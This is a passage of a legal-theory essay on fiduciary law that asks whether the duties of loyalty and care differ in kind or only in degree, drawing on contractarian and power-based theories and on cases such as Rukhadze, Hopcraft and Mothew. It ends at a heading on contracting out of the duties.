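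The reply is strongest where the fiduciary has real discretion. Anna's trustee was supposed to divide the money as he thought best, and he did divide it. Stephen Smith could say that the trustee failed at his task, which was to divide the money according to the grandchildren's needs, because he divided it according to their politics. But that description of the task already includes the trustee's reasons. Accepting it means giving up the claim that only deeds matter, though the requirement could still be contractual.

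In *Pernicious Loyalty*, Gold cites the legal philosopher James Penner among writers who question whether loyalty is a virtue. In the title of his chapter, Penner also asks whether loyalty helps to explain fiduciary liability even if it is a virtue. Gold's examples show why somemight doubt that loyalty is always good. A director devoted to her shareholders may do great damage to the environment, and a lawyer's zeal for a client may produce an unjust result.

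Defenders of the kind thesis need to show only that loyalty is a different sort of requirement from care. They don't need to show that it is a virtue, because a requirement can be distinctive without always being admirable.

Penner's other question is harder to set aside, because ordinary loyalty seems to involve affection, which no court can demand. Galoob and Leib respond by separating feelings from reasons. They discuss Vinson Washington, who was sentenced to death for murder and claimed that his lawyer had hated him and sabotaged his defence. The court said the hatred would matter only if the lawyer had acted on it and this had changed the outcome. So the law does not require a lawyer to like her client. It requires less than the loyalty of a friend, and Penner might fairly ask whether that should still be called loyalty.

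### Proving what someone was thinking

A fiduciary with bad motives can usually offer a good reason for what she did. A lawyer who fails to look for an alibi witness may be punishing a client she despises, or she may think the witness would do more harm than good.

Courts are wary of inquiring into an agent's reasons. Criddle (2017), in *The Method In Fiduciary Law's Mixed Messages*, notes that American courts praise the finest loyalty but rarely set a decision aside unless there is an unauthorized conflict of interest or another flagrant abuse of power. In *Saxon Woods*, Lord Briggs quoted a judge who in 1878 refused to "dive into the recesses" of a director's mind to find out whether he thought his dishonest act was honest.

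Motives can be relevant even when they are hard to prove. Whether a killing is murder depends on what the killer intended, and juries routinely decide that. Judges also examine fiduciaries' states of mind when they have to. Under American bankruptcy law, a person who misuses money as a fiduciary may be unable to escape the debt, but only if she knew she was acting improperly or was grossly reckless about it. Alaska's Supreme Court considered Friedman's motives when it decided how serious his breach was.

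Galoob and Leib give two reasons why courts might enforce the standard so rarely. First, clear prohibitions deter people who care only about punishment, while a vague and demanding ideal encourages well-meaning fiduciaries to think about what they owe. Second, a fiduciary who serves her principal only because she fears a lawsuit may be acting for the wrong reason, so heavy enforcement could defeat its own purpose. Both explanations are plausible, but they make the theory hard to test, because decisions that punish bad motives support it and it can also explain their absence.

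If a firm programs an automated investment adviser to favour the firm's own products over better ones, the people at the firm have betrayed the client in the usual way. But some systems rely on patterns that neither the customers nor the programmers can understand. Galoob and Leib think these systems do not seem to allow the same kind of betrayal, so their theory gives less clear support for applying fiduciary duties to them. This is odd because a client who cannot tell why the system chose a fund may feel that he needs more protection.

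### What a contractarian can accept

Galoob and Leib present their view as a challenge to contractarians, who, they say, define loyalty by what a fiduciary does. But the contract thesis is about where the duty comes from, and people can make agreements about a fiduciary's reasons. A parent who sets up a trust could require the trustee to divide the money according to the children's needs and ignore their politics. Easterbrook and Fischel already say that an agent promises loyalty to the principal's goal, which is close to Laby's idea of adopting the principal's ends.

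The parties would also have a good economic reason to choose such a term. Suppose two advisers recommend the same fund today, one because it suits the client and the other because she wants to spite a rival fund manager. The client cannot foresee every decision the advisers will have to make. The first adviser is likely to choose well in unforeseen situations, while the second will do so only when acting on her grudge happens to benefit the client. The adviser's reasons therefore matter more when the contract leaves more decisions open. Henry Smith's *Why Fiduciary Law Is Equitable* defends a related view, in which fiduciary law guards against people who might exploit gaps in the rules.

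Galoob and Leib argue that a hypothetical bargain can rule out an agent who plans from the start to wreck the principal's business, because her promise is fraudulent, but not an agent who turns against him later. This seems wrong. A promise not to sabotage the business covers next year as well as today, just as a promise to pay rent does. The parties could also agree that attempts count as breaches, even though contract law does not usually treat them that way. Galoob and Leib reply that a contractarian who says this admits that a fiduciary's thinking matters more than an ordinary contracting party's. A contractarian can admit that, because it concerns what the parties promised, not whether their promise is the source of the duty.

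Lionel Smith has a better objection. Suppose you give Smith a cheque and he agrees to bank it and keep the money separate for you. He is a trustee and owes you fiduciary duties. If you instead give him a valuable letter and he agrees to keep it safe, he is not a fiduciary. The promises are much the same, so Smith doubts that they explain the difference. A contractarian might answer that the trustee becomes the legal owner of the money and can dispose of it, which makes him harder to control than someone looking after a letter. But this answer relies on the trustee's power as well as his promise.

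So a contractarian who accepts that loyalty is a requirement on the agent's reasons can keep the contract thesis, but she has to give up the simple form of the degree thesis. Misreading a forecast would then be a different kind of wrong from taking $20,000, however much the misreading cost.

She would still disagree with Lionel Smith about why reasons matter. She thinks they matter because they help predict what an agent will do. But Anna's trustee may never make another decision, and his prejudice did no harm, so there may be nothing left to predict. She can reply that whoever set up the trust would have wanted the rule anyway, before knowing which grandchild the trustee's prejudice would favour. Smith would say that the trustee was never entitled to use his power that way, whatever anyone would have wanted.

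## Loyalty as the principal's exclusive claim on the agent's power

Anna's trustee was not entitled to use his power to punish two grandchildren for their politics. The legal scholar Paul Miller (2013) offers an explanation that doesn't rely on motives, arguing in *Justifying Fiduciary Duties* that a fiduciary's power belongs to the principal. A disloyal fiduciary treats the power as his own, while a careless one uses it badly on the principal's behalf. If Miller is right, loyalty differs in kind from care, and a court can often tell them apart without examining the fiduciary's state of mind.

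### Power that comes from someone else

When a manager signs a lease for her company, the company has to pay the rent and she does not. She can commit the company only because it has the legal capacity to make contracts and has let her exercise it. Miller thinks every fiduciary has power of this sort. He uses "power" to mean authority, not strength or influence. An agent whom a borrower has authorized can sell her house in her name, but a moneylender cannot, however much influence he has over her.

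His argument has four steps:

1. People pursue their own ends through legal capacities, such as the capacity to make contracts or to sell property.
2. A fiduciary exercises capacities that come from someone else, and within the limits of the job she stands in for that person.
3. Her power is therefore one of the principal's means, and she may use it only for the principal's ends.
4. If she uses it for herself or a third party, she takes something to which the principal has an exclusive claim.

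The argument needs an extra step for trusts, because the trustee's power usually comes from the person who set up the trust, not the beneficiary. Miller says a parent who puts money in trust dedicates the power over it to the child, so that power counts as the child's from then on.

On Miller's account, loyalty requires the fiduciary to use the power for the principal's ends, but not to succeed in achieving them. The manager who misread the sales forecast used the company's power to buy goods for the company, though she bought the wrong things. The manager who overpaid herself used the company's power to pay people, but for her own benefit. The one who played golf mostly left her powers unused. Only the overpaid manager took over a power that belonged to the company, although Fischel and Bradley treated golf and overpayment as equivalent because each cost the owners $20,000. Miller's account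 therefore separates shirking from self-dealing, whereas the accounts based on an agent's reasons tend to count both as disloyal.

Miller can also explain why a fiduciary may keep a profit if the principal consents. People can give away part of what is theirs, and the principal does this by consenting.

Miller thinks the contract thesis gets the content of the duty wrong. He argues that if loyalty were an implied term, it would change with the parties' expectations and the customs of their trade, yet the ban on conflicts of interest applies to every fiduciary. Easterbrook and Fischel's best evidence was that fiduciary duties vary a great deal. Miller could answer part of this by saying that the banks and franchisors they list, who owe no loyalty, are not fiduciaries. But he also cites a handbook by Warren Seavey that says duties of loyalty vary "only in intensity", and a contractarian can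 reasonably ask why they vary even that much.

### The rules against conflicts and secret profits

English courts enforce loyalty mainly through two rules. The no-conflict rule forbids a fiduciary to act where her own interests conflict, or might conflict, with her duty to the principal. Wilde (2025), in *Causation and the fiduciary 'No Profit' rule*, illustrates it with a nineteenth-century case, *Aberdeen Rail Co v Blaikie Brothers*. A railway company ordered iron chairs, the brackets that hold rails in place, from a firm in which the company's chairman was a partner. He had a duty as chairman to get the lowest price, but as a partner he wanted the highest. The House of Lords held that the firm could not enforce the contract.

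A fiduciary can also have a conflict when she stands to gain nothing, for instance if she negotiates a sale for both the buyer and the seller. Miller says she commits the same wrong whether she uses the principal's power for her own ends or for someone else's, so disloyalty does not require greed.

The no-profit rule forbids a fiduciary to keep a profit made from her position. Lawyers often trace it to *Keech v Sandford* (1726). A trustee held the lease of a market's profits for a child. When the lease was about to run out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. The Lord Chancellor did not accuse him of fraud, but made him hand over the lease and the profits. He said it was "very obvious" what would happen if trustees could take leases this way, presumably meaning that they would not try very hard to renew them for their beneficiaries.

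*Causation and Breach of Fiduciary Duty* (2006) argues that the two rules call for different remedies. If a conflict leads to a loss, the fiduciary compensates the principal, and the court has to ask whether the breach caused the loss. If the fiduciary makes a forbidden profit, the court takes the profit, a remedy called disgorgement, and does not need to find any loss.

### A manager who costs the owners nothing

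Suppose a fourth manager works all her hours and does her job well. At a trade fair she attends for the company, a supplier mentions he wants to sell a plot of land quickly. The company has no use for land and no money to spare. She buys the plot with her own savings, sells it a month later for $20,000 more, and tells nobody.

| Manager | Owners' loss | Manager's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plays golf for 200 hours | $20,000 | $8,000 worth of golf |
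| Overpays herself | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Misreads a forecast | $20,000 | $0 |
| Profits from the land | $0 | $20,000 |

A court that looked only at the owners' losses would find nothing wrong with the fourth manager's conduct. English law would probably still make her hand over the $20,000 if she owed the company fiduciary duties, because she found the opportunity while doing her job.

This is awkward for the degree thesis, which treats all breaches as the same wrong in different amounts and so needs a way to measure the amount. The land deal would not count as a wrong if we measured the owners' loss, and misreading the forecast would not count as one if we measured the manager's gain, though the law might treat it as careless.

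A defender of the degree thesis can measure expected losses instead. If managers could keep such profits, some would spend trade fairs looking for land rather than customers, and some would take deals that their companies wanted. The fourth manager is then like a driver who speeds home without hitting anyone. She did no damage, but she broke a rule that reduces damage on average.

This reply is good and close to the Lord Chancellor's reasoning in *Keech*, but it changes what the wrong is. Fischel and Bradley compared managers who had each made the owners poorer, while the fourth manager's offence is doing something that often makes owners poorer. Anyone who gives this reply must also explain why the manager must pay exactly $20,000, which is neither what the company lost nor an estimate of what it might have lost.

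### A $134 million profit

The UK Supreme Court considered these questions in *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners GP Ltd* (2025). The Georgian billionaire Badri Patarkatsishvili died in 2008, leaving assets hidden around the world. Salford Capital Partners began recovering them for his family while it negotiated a contract for the work. Irakli Rukhadze and two colleagues, who owed fiduciary duties to Salford or a related business, did much of the recovery. They fell out with Salford's owner, disparaged him to the family and resigned in 2011, planning to take over the recovery. The family gave them the contract the next year.

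They made a net profit of $179 million. The trial judge let them keep a quarter of it for their work and skill, and ordered them to hand over the remaining $134 million. She did not decide whether Salford would have won the contract if they had stayed loyal, so the award did not depend on showing that Salford had lost anything.

The three men argued that a fiduciary should not have to give up a profit he would have made anyway. They said they could have resigned before doing anything disloyal and then won the same contract. If that argument failed, they wanted to keep half, because the judge had found that without the breach the parties would probably have agreed to share the profits equally. In March 2025 all seven judges rejected the appeal. Wilde thinks the argument for half deserved more attention and was arguably right.

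Lord Briggs, writing for a majority of four, said that the profits of a fiduciary position belong in equity to the principal. The fiduciary holds them on trust for her from the moment he receives them, so he must pay them over, and his only wrong may be keeping them. Wilde reports that Lord Burrows, who disagreed with the majority on this point, compared the fiduciary on their view to someone who owes a debt rather than damages. A borrower can't reduce his debt by showing that the lender would have wasted the money.

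This is close to Miller's view. But Lord Briggs also said the essential purpose of the no-profit rule is to protect fiduciaries from temptation, which is the economist's explanation. He saw no tension between the two ideas.

The other three judges agreed that the men had to pay, but for different reasons, according to the UK Supreme Court's summary. Lord Leggatt would replace the no-profit rule with a ban on using the principal's property, information or opportunities without permission. He and Lord Burrows regarded an order to hand over the profit as a remedy for a breach of duty, not as the enforcement of a debt. Lady Rose thought any change was a matter for Parliament.

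They had asked the court to depart from *Boardman v Phipps*, a House of Lords decision from the 1960s that is harder to defend. Boardman and Tom Phipps used their position as fiduciaries of a family trust to make a profitable investment. They acted honestly, risked their own money and also enriched the trust, but they still had to account for their profit. Lord Leggatt said that an appeal on similar facts would deserve serious consideration, since it is hard to see why the law should discourage fiduciaries from enriching their principals.

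*Boardman* is good evidence that, in English law, a fiduciary can be disloyal without having bad motives or causing harm. The case fits Miller's theory, on which a profit can belong to the principal however honestly the fiduciary made it. It supports the theory less clearly, because many people will think the result was unfair.

### Whether disgorgement deters

Easterbrook and Fischel, in *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law*, compare fiduciary duties to laws against bank robbery. Banks do not search everyone who walks in, because it is cheaper to punish robbers. Similarly, shareholders who cannot watch a manager all day can rely on the threat of a penalty. Cooter and Freedman point out that misappropriation is profitable and hard to prove. An award based only on loss might therefore not deter a disloyal fiduciary, so courts take her profit instead.

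Suppose the fourth manager has a one-in-four chance of being caught. If *p* is that chance, her expected gain is

expected gain = profit − *p* × payment if caught

If she has to hand over her $20,000 profit, her expected gain is $20,000 − $5,000, or $15,000. She should still buy the land if money is all she cares about.

| Payment if caught | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| The company's loss ($0) | $20,000 |
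| Her profit ($20,000) | $15,000 |
| Three times her profit ($60,000) | $5,000 |
| Four times her profit ($80,000) | $0 |

Disgorgement deters her more than damages for loss would, but a court would have to take four times what she made to remove the temptation entirely. Lord Leggatt raised a similar point in *Rukhadze*. He asked why a court should not take three times the profit if the aim were to deter by punishing, and concluded that equity, the body of law that governs fiduciaries, does not aim to punish.

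Disgorgement is even less helpful against the manager who overpaid herself. Her gain and the owners' loss are both $20,000, so taking her gain deters her no more than making her compensate them. The difficulty of catching disloyal managers is therefore a reason to raise penalties, but not to base them on the gain.

An economist could reply that disgorgement is rarely the only thing a manager has to fear. If being caught would also cost her $60,000 in lost salary and reputation, the expected gain from the land deal would fall to zero. Courts can also make it easier to win a case once suspicion arises, as Cooter and Freedman recommend. The no-conflict rule does this, since nobody has to prove that the chairman of the railway company overpaid for the chairs. But even if easier proof raised the fourth manager's risk of disgorgement to one in two, disgorgement alone would still leave her an expected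 gain of $10,000, because it removes the whole gain only if she is certain to be caught.

The better economic argument is that disgorgement encourages fiduciaries to ask permission. Suppose the company would have let the manager keep half of the $20,000 profit if she had asked. She would make $10,000 by asking. If she keeps quiet, she can expect $15,000 when the chance of being caught is one in four, but less than $10,000 when it is above one in two, which gives her a reason to ask.

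Now suppose courts let fiduciaries keep whatever the principal would have allowed, as Rukhadze and his colleagues wanted. The manager would make $20,000 if nobody found out and $10,000 if somebody did. She could never do worse by keeping quiet, so she would have no financial reason to ask. This is a strong argument for ignoring what the principal would have agreed to. Lord Briggs made a similar point. *Accounting for Profits* (2025), a note on the case in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, also defends the strict rule because it encourages disclosure.

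Deterrence therefore explains why courts refuse to speculate about consent, but not why they take the profit and no more. Miller can explain this limit, because if the profit belongs to the principal, she should get all of it and nothing else. Gordon Smith, reviewing Miller's work for the legal website Jotwell in 2013, reports that Miller regards disgorgement as upholding the principal's exclusive claim on the power. On this view, disgorgement corrects a wrong between two people and is not a fine paid to the victim.

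Miller's explanation has problems too, because even if a power belongs to the principal, it does not follow that everything someone earns with it does. If a painter borrows his neighbour's ladder without asking and earns $500 with it, most people would say he owes the neighbour a fair price for the use of the ladder, not $500. Miller needs a reason to treat a fiduciary more strictly than the painter. He can say that a fiduciary has undertaken to use the power only for the principal, whereas the painter promised his neighbour nothing. But then the undertaking partly explains the stricter treatment, as a contractarian would expect.

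The fourth manager also bought the land in her own name and her own money. She used an opportunity that came with her job, but she didn't exercise the company's legal capacity. Lord Leggatt's rule might cover her if the opportunity belonged to the company, and the majority's rule probably would because her profit came from her position. Miller's theory covers her less clearly than it covers a manager who signs the company's cheques.

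It is also not obvious why a judge could let Rukhadze and his colleagues keep a quarter of the $179 million if all of it belonged to their principals. Lord Burrows thought such an allowance might be part of working out the true net profit, since the fiduciary's labour is a cost. He also thought courts should not normally grant one after a deliberate breach, but refusing it for that reason sounds more like punishment than a calculation of profit. *Accounting for Profits* calls the basis of the allowance opaque. The allowance does not fit the deterrence theory either, because letting the fourth manager keep a quarter of her profit even when caught would raise her expected gain from $15,000 to $16,250.

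### Car dealers and their commissions

Because loyalty is so demanding, it matters a great deal who owes it. In August 2025, the UK Supreme Court decided in *Hopcraft v Close Brothers Limited* that car dealers do not normally owe it to customers for whom they arrange finance. In such a sale, the dealer agrees a price with the customer and then finds a lender, which pays the dealer a commission. Three sets of customers complained that nobody had told them about the commission, or that they had been told only that the dealer might receive one. They argued that it was a bribe or a secret profit, and the Court of Appeal had agreed.

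The Supreme Court reversed that decision. A bribe in this sense, like a secret profit, requires a recipient who owes loyalty to someone else. The dealers had never undertaken to put their own interests aside. They were trying to sell cars, and any reasonable customer would have known it. The court said that a dealer can offer to look for the best deal without promising to act selflessly.

One customer, Marcus Johnson, won on another ground, the Consumer Credit Act 1974, which lets courts intervene if the relationship between a lender and a borrower is unfair. His dealer's commission was a quarter of the sum he borrowed and 55 per cent of the total charge for credit. The documents also gave the false impression that the dealer was choosing among several lenders, when one lender had the right of first refusal. The court weighed these facts against Johnson's failure to read the documents and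 awarded him the commission with interest.

The size of the commission was a powerful reason to call Johnson's loan unfair, but the court said that failing to disclose a commission would not always be enough. If the dealer had been a fiduciary, even a small secret commission would have been a breach. English law therefore treats unfairness to borrowers as a matter of degree, but loyalty as something a person either owes or does not. We would expect this if the kind thesis were true, but it is not decisive, because a contractarian can say that a flat ban is cheaper to apply than a test that weighs many facts.

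*Hopcraft* partly supports Miller, because one of the court's reasons was that the dealers had no authority to make contracts for their customers. But the court's general test was whether a person has taken responsibility for another's property or affairs in circumstances that carry an expectation of loyalty. This test suits contractarians because it looks for an undertaking. The court also accepted that someone with a duty to give disinterested advice can be a fiduciary. An adviser who only makes recommendations can influence her client, but she has none of his legal authority because he signs the contracts himself. Miller's definition of power seems to exclude her, although she is the sort of person from whom clients most expect loyalty.

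### Loyalty as protection for other duties

Matthew Conaglen's *Fiduciary Loyalty* (2010) takes a position between Miller and the economists. Its subtitle, *Protecting the Due Performance of Non-fiduciary Duties*, states the main idea. A fiduciary has ordinary duties, such as following the terms of a trust or buying supplies at a good price. The rules of loyalty keep her away from temptations that might lead her to perform them badly. The chairman of the railway company had a duty to buy chairs cheaply, and the no-conflict rule protected that duty.

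Similarly, a football referee who bets on a match breaks the rule against betting even if he makes every decision correctly. The rule exists to protect good refereeing, but breaking it is not an extreme case of refereeing badly.

Wilde reports that Conaglen justifies the no-profit rule in the same way. A profit made from a fiduciary position usually involves a conflict of interest, so courts can take it without proving a conflict in each case. The fourth manager was at the trade fair to look for things the company could use, and talking about land for her own benefit might have distracted her. Conaglen admits that the cases do not settle whether the no-profit rule can apply when there is clearly no conflict. Such a case would help decide between him and Miller, because on Miller's view the profit could still belong to the principal. But *Accounting for Profits* says the question will rarely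 matter, since there is nearly always a conflict.

Miller rejects the idea that loyalty depends on other duties. He says that those duties have their own remedies, and that a fiduciary owes loyalty because she holds the principal's power. Conaglen could reply that those remedies come too late if nobody can tell that a conflicted manager did her job badly.

Conaglen's view supports a modest form of the thesis that loyalty and care differ in kind. A fiduciary can break the protective rule while performing her other duties perfectly, as the referee did, or perform them badly without any conflict, as the manager who misread the forecast did. Disloyalty is therefore not a more serious form of carelessness. But on his view the law guards against both for much the same reason, which is that principals suffer when fiduciaries do their jobs badly. Easterbrook and Fischel could accept that reason and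 add that the parties would have agreed to the protection. Even Cooter and Freedman, who take an economic approach, write in *The Fiduciary Relationship* (1991) of "two distinct types of wrongdoing", each of which the law controls with a duty.

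## Whether care is a fiduciary duty at all

English judges separate the two duties more sharply than Cooter and Freedman do. They hold that a fiduciary owes a duty of care, but that it is not a fiduciary duty. Some American opponents of the contract thesis agree, but others think care and loyalty are parts of a single duty. So we can't infer from someone's view of the contract thesis whether he thinks the two duties differ in kind.

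### A solicitor's incompetent best

The leading English decision is the Court of Appeal's *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew* (1996). In August 1988, a solicitor named Mothew acted for a couple buying a house for £73,000 and for the building society lending them £59,000. The society required the couple to find the other £14,000 without borrowing. They planned to raise it by selling their old house, but they owed money to Barclays, which agreed to leave £3,350 of the debt outstanding in return for a second mortgage on the new house. Mothew knew about this, but he told the society that there was no other borrowing, either because he had forgotten or because he did not realise that an old debt counted.

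The couple defaulted, and the society sold the house in 1991 for a little under £53,000. Mothew admitted negligence and breach of contract. But he said the society would have made the loan anyway, since lenders were competing hard for business in 1988 and the society later consented to the second mortgage without showing concern. If he was right, his mistake had not caused the society's loss, and the society could not recover that loss in negligence or contract. So it also accused him of breach of trust and fiduciary duty, and argued that these claims did not require it to show that it would have refused the loan.

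Two lower courts ruled for the society on this basis, but the Court of Appeal reversed them. In his best-known sentence, quoted in the case summary *Mothew (T/a Stapley and Co) v Bristol and West Building Society*, Lord Justice Millett wrote that "A servant who loyally does his incompetent best for his master is not unfaithful". Nobody had accused Mothew of lying, so the society had to prove that his mistake caused its loss.

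In *Leeds and Holbeck Building Society v Arthur and Cole* (2001), the High Court held that a lender alleging breach of fiduciary duty must show that its solicitor withheld information intentionally and consciously. The same omission from a solicitor's report can therefore be careless or disloyal, depending on whether he left the information out deliberately.

Bruner (2013), in *Is the Corporate Director's Duty of Care a "Fiduciary" Duty?*, explains that Millett reserved the word "fiduciary" for duties that only fiduciaries owe and that have their own remedies. Surveyors and drivers also owe duties of care, but generally not duties of loyalty. The Companies Act 2006 preserves the distinction by making every duty it lists for British directors enforceable like other fiduciary duties, except the duty of care, skill and diligence. Courts in Canada and Australia largely agree, and one Canadian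 judge called it "a perversion of words" to describe simple carelessness as a breach of fiduciary duty.

American law is less consistent. Partnership law calls both duties fiduciary, while the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* calls only loyalty fiduciary and describes care as a duty of performance. DeMott, the Restatement's lead drafter, had argued in *Beyond Metaphor* that care is not distinctively fiduciary, because many people owe it outside fiduciary relationships.

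Loyalty may differ from care only in degree even though only fiduciaries owe it. Similarly, only airline pilots have to follow the rules on pilots' rest, but flying while tired may still be a more dangerous version of driving a lorry while tired. Millett's remark about the incompetent servant is more relevant, because it implies that honest incompetence, however great, is never disloyalty, which the degree thesis seems to deny. Defenders of the thesis could answer that the court was deciding which remedies a lender can have, and that the law often draws a sharp line across a gradual difference, as it does with speed limits.

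### How Delaware merged the duties

Delaware's Supreme Court took almost the opposite approach in *Cede v. Technicolor* (1993), a dispute over the sale of a film-processing company. The trial judge, Chancellor William Allen, had required the plaintiffs to prove that the directors' carelessness caused a loss, but according to Bruner, the Supreme Court held that they did not have to. It described care and loyalty as "the traditional hallmarks of a fiduciary" and ruled that a breach of either removes the protection of the business judgment rule. The directors then had to prove that the sale was entirely fair, which they eventually did. Under a similar rule in England, Mothew would have had to prove that the loan was fair to the society, and the society would not have had to prove that he caused its loss.

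Bruner doubts that the Delaware court could have reached this result without first calling care a fiduciary duty, which made it seem natural to give breaches of care and loyalty the same consequences. He thinks the consequences should differ because the duties address different problems. A director can usually avoid disloyalty by watching her own dealings, but she can't so easily avoid decisions that turn out badly. Strict enforcement of loyalty therefore discourages conflicts of interest, but enforcing care as strictly would discourage directors from taking useful risks.

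Care may still be special when a fiduciary owes it. Tort law, which covers accidents and other civil wrongs, also imposes a duty of care. Goldberg (2019), in *The Fiduciary Duty of Care*, observes that the fiduciary duty is usually less demanding and less vigorously enforced, but that a fiduciary can be liable for breaching it even if the beneficiary suffers no injury.

Because the second difference makes care look more like loyalty, Goldberg's account gives some support to people who call care fiduciary. But the first difference makes care look less like loyalty, so the account doesn't show that carelessness is a mild form of disloyalty. The account also makes the English view look incomplete as a general account, since a fiduciary's duty of care may not be simply the duty everyone else owes.

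### Whether merging the duties weakens loyalty

Bruner also worries that grouping the duties together helps contractarians weaken loyalty. American companies can waive damages for carelessness. If disloyalty differs from carelessness only in degree, it is hard to see why they should not be allowed to waive damages for disloyalty too.

Some of his evidence comes from a May 1986 meeting of the American Law Institute. The legal scholar Douglas Branson, who was there, reported that Easterbrook wanted the Institute's draft to let companies exempt directors and officers from all or part of the duty of loyalty. Branson wrote in 1988 that the economic analysis, by treating loyalty and care as similar, implied that companies should be free to opt out of both. Delaware passed its statute on waivers for carelessness in July 1986, so Easterbrook was arguing for waivers of loyalty before he had that statute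 as a precedent.

He did not need the comparison with care, because he could argue more directly from the contract thesis. If loyalty is a term the parties would have chosen, they should presumably be free to choose something else. A house buyer can give up both a survey and a guarantee that the seller will leave the curtains, even though the two have little in common. Separating loyalty from care would therefore block one argument for waiving loyalty, but it would not affect the contractarian's main argument.

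The history also makes it hard to blame the grouping for most of the decline in the duty of loyalty. In *The Diminishing Duty of Loyalty*, Velasco (2018) argues that legal changes have greatly curtailed enforcement of the duty. But he cites Harold Marsh, who argued more than fifty years earlier that the duty had already weakened substantially over the previous century. Much of the decline therefore came before Fischel and Bradley wrote, though Bruner may still be right that their argument could make it worse.

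He wants Delaware to pass a statute allowing damages against directors for disloyalty but not for carelessness. He would define disloyalty to include financial conflicts of interest, other improper personal benefits, conscious wrongdoing and conscious failures to act. He does not insist that Delaware stop calling care a fiduciary duty. The label may encourage directors to take care seriously even when they face no damages, and dropping it after decades might seem to demote care.

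### Velasco's single duty

Velasco treats fiduciary duty as a single duty to act in the beneficiary's interests in all relevant respects, and he has a practical reason for including care in it. If the law required only loyalty, fiduciaries would have to avoid conflicts of interest but would not have to do the job well.

This sounds like Fischel and Bradley's view, but in *Empowering Courts in Corporate Law* (2017), Velasco says the law imposes the duty because a fiduciary has power over someone else's interests and could abuse that power, not because the duty comes from a bargain.

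But two rules can share a purpose without being versions of the same rule, as the betting referee showed. We can still say that the referee has a single duty to give both teams a fair match, and that betting on the match and misjudging fouls are two ways of breaching that duty.

In *How Many Fiduciary Duties Are There in Corporate Law?*, Velasco (2010) calls the question misleading but says that, if we must ask it, the best answer is five, one for each way the law enforces the duties. Mozal replies that Delaware recognizes only two. In *A Theory of Calibrated Fiduciary Duties in Firms*, Rhee (2026) holds that a single fiduciary rule governs all kinds of firm, yet he describes the differences in how the law formulates care and good faith as "quantum contrasts", so someone can believe in one general duty without believing that breaches fall on a smooth scale.

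It is less clear what Velasco's single duty requires. He says that a court would ideally read the fiduciary's mind to see whether she was acting entirely in the beneficiary's interests. Since courts cannot do this, they look for proxies for bad faith, such as conflicts of interest and negligence.

As far as anyone alleged, Mothew would pass the mind-reading test, because he overlooked something rather than favouring the couple over the society. If negligence matters only as a sign of bad faith, a court that knew he was honest should find no breach. But Velasco also says that fiduciaries must pursue their beneficiaries' interests with skill and diligence, and Mothew failed to do that, however good his intentions were. Velasco can include honest effort and skill and diligence in one duty, but a fiduciary can still meet the first requirement without meeting the other.

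### Two separate questions

Whether loyalty and care are contractual duties is a separate question from whether they are continuous, meaning that breaches of the two differ only in degree. People have combined the answers in several ways.

| Position | Are the duties contractual? | Are they continuous? |
|---|---|---|
| Easterbrook and Fischel | Yes | Yes |
| Sitkoff | Only in the loose sense that the relationship is voluntary | He lists two general duties |
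| Millett | They arise from an undertaking, which need not be a contract | No |
| Bruner | No | No |
| Miller | No | No |
| Velasco | No, the law imposes them | They are aspects of one duty, which leaves the question open |

Goldberg's two differences are consistent with either answer to each question. Parties could have agreed to a lenient duty of care that applies even without injury, or the law could have imposed one.

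A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2021) defends an older view, close to Millett's, that directors owe duties because they agree to perform a role and receive the power to perform it. On this view, "fiduciary" is just a label for people in this position, not the source of their duties. The post derives care from the same agreement as the duties to act in good faith and avoid conflicts, but still counts them as separate duties. A contractarian could therefore accept that loyalty and care differ in kind.

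Nobody in the table clearly holds that the duties differ only in degree but are not contractual, though the position is coherent. A judge might think the law should minimize the harm fiduciaries do, whatever they would have agreed to, and should grade every breach by the harm it was likely to cause.

### Taking on work beyond one's skill

Suppose a solicitor who has only handled house sales agrees to handle the sale of a client's company. He knows he cannot do it properly, but he wants the £30,000 fee and does not mention his inexperience. He then tries as hard as he can, but misses a clause in the contract that costs the client £200,000.

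From the day he starts, this solicitor does his incompetent best, like Millett's servant. But he also hides his inexperience, which the client needs to know about, and he does it for money. He may not have been her fiduciary when he accepted the job, so perhaps the duty of loyalty did not yet apply. But he keeps hiding it after he becomes her solicitor, when she could still replace him.

His concealment and his mistake are separate failures, because either could have happened without the other. If he had missed nothing, he would still have deceived her. If he had admitted his inexperience and she had hired him anyway because he was cheap, missing the clause would have been careless at most. The concealment may also have caused the £200,000 loss, since she would probably have hired someone else if he had told her the truth.

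Cases like this would cause trouble for Bruner's statute. If directors paid damages only for disloyalty, shareholders who lost money through a director's incompetence would have a strong reason to allege that she knew she was incompetent. Bruner's definition of disloyalty includes improper benefits and conscious wrongdoing, so it might cover a director who joined a bank's board for the fee knowing she could not follow its accounts. Courts would then have to decide what she knew about her own abilities.

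Something similar happened after Delaware allowed companies to waive damages for carelessness. Bruner recounts how shareholders' lawyers presented failures of oversight as bad faith, which the waivers did not cover. The dispute over good faith lasted until *Stone v. Ritter*, when the court required a sustained or systematic failure of oversight to show a lack of good faith. Courts could set a similarly high bar for directors who take on work beyond their skill. That would protect directors who only doubted their abilities, but also some who knew they could not do the job.

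Velasco could find a breach more easily, because both the solicitor's silence and his mistake were failures to act in his client's interests in all relevant respects. But to choose a remedy, a court would still need to know whether he had deceived her or only made a mistake. His mistake is a reason to make him pay for her loss, while his silence might also be a reason to make him return the fee.

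## Whether the parties can contract out of either duty

The solicitor's client could have accepted his inexperience in return for a lower fee. It is harder to imagine her agreeing to let him deceive her. Many people think fiduciary duties in general work this way, so that a principal can excuse carelessness but cannot waive loyalty. If they are right, Easterbrook and Fischel have a problem, because people can usually replace or drop a contract term that a court would otherwise supply.

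Rules about waiver are evidence for or against both the contract thesis and the degree thesis. The contract thesis predicts that the parties can waive either duty. The degree thesis predicts that any limits on waiver will depend on how much harm a waiver is likely to do, not on which duty it concerns.

In American law, whether the parties can contract out of either duty depends on the type of relationship, and Delaware alone has three sets of rules. In the table, an LLC is a limited liability company, a type of business whose owners set most of its rules by agreement.

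| Relationship | Carelessness | Disloyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware corporation | The charter may remove directors' liability for damages | The charter may not remove liability for damages, but the company may give up specified business opportunities |
| Delaware LLC or partnership | The agreement may eliminate the duty | The agreement may eliminate the duty, but not the implied covenant of good faith |
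| Trust, under the general American rule | The trust may excuse honest carelessness | The trust may permit self-dealing, but not bad faith or unfairness |
| Trust, under Delaware's statute | The trust may excuse even recklessness | The trust may not excuse wilful misconduct |

### What a company can give up

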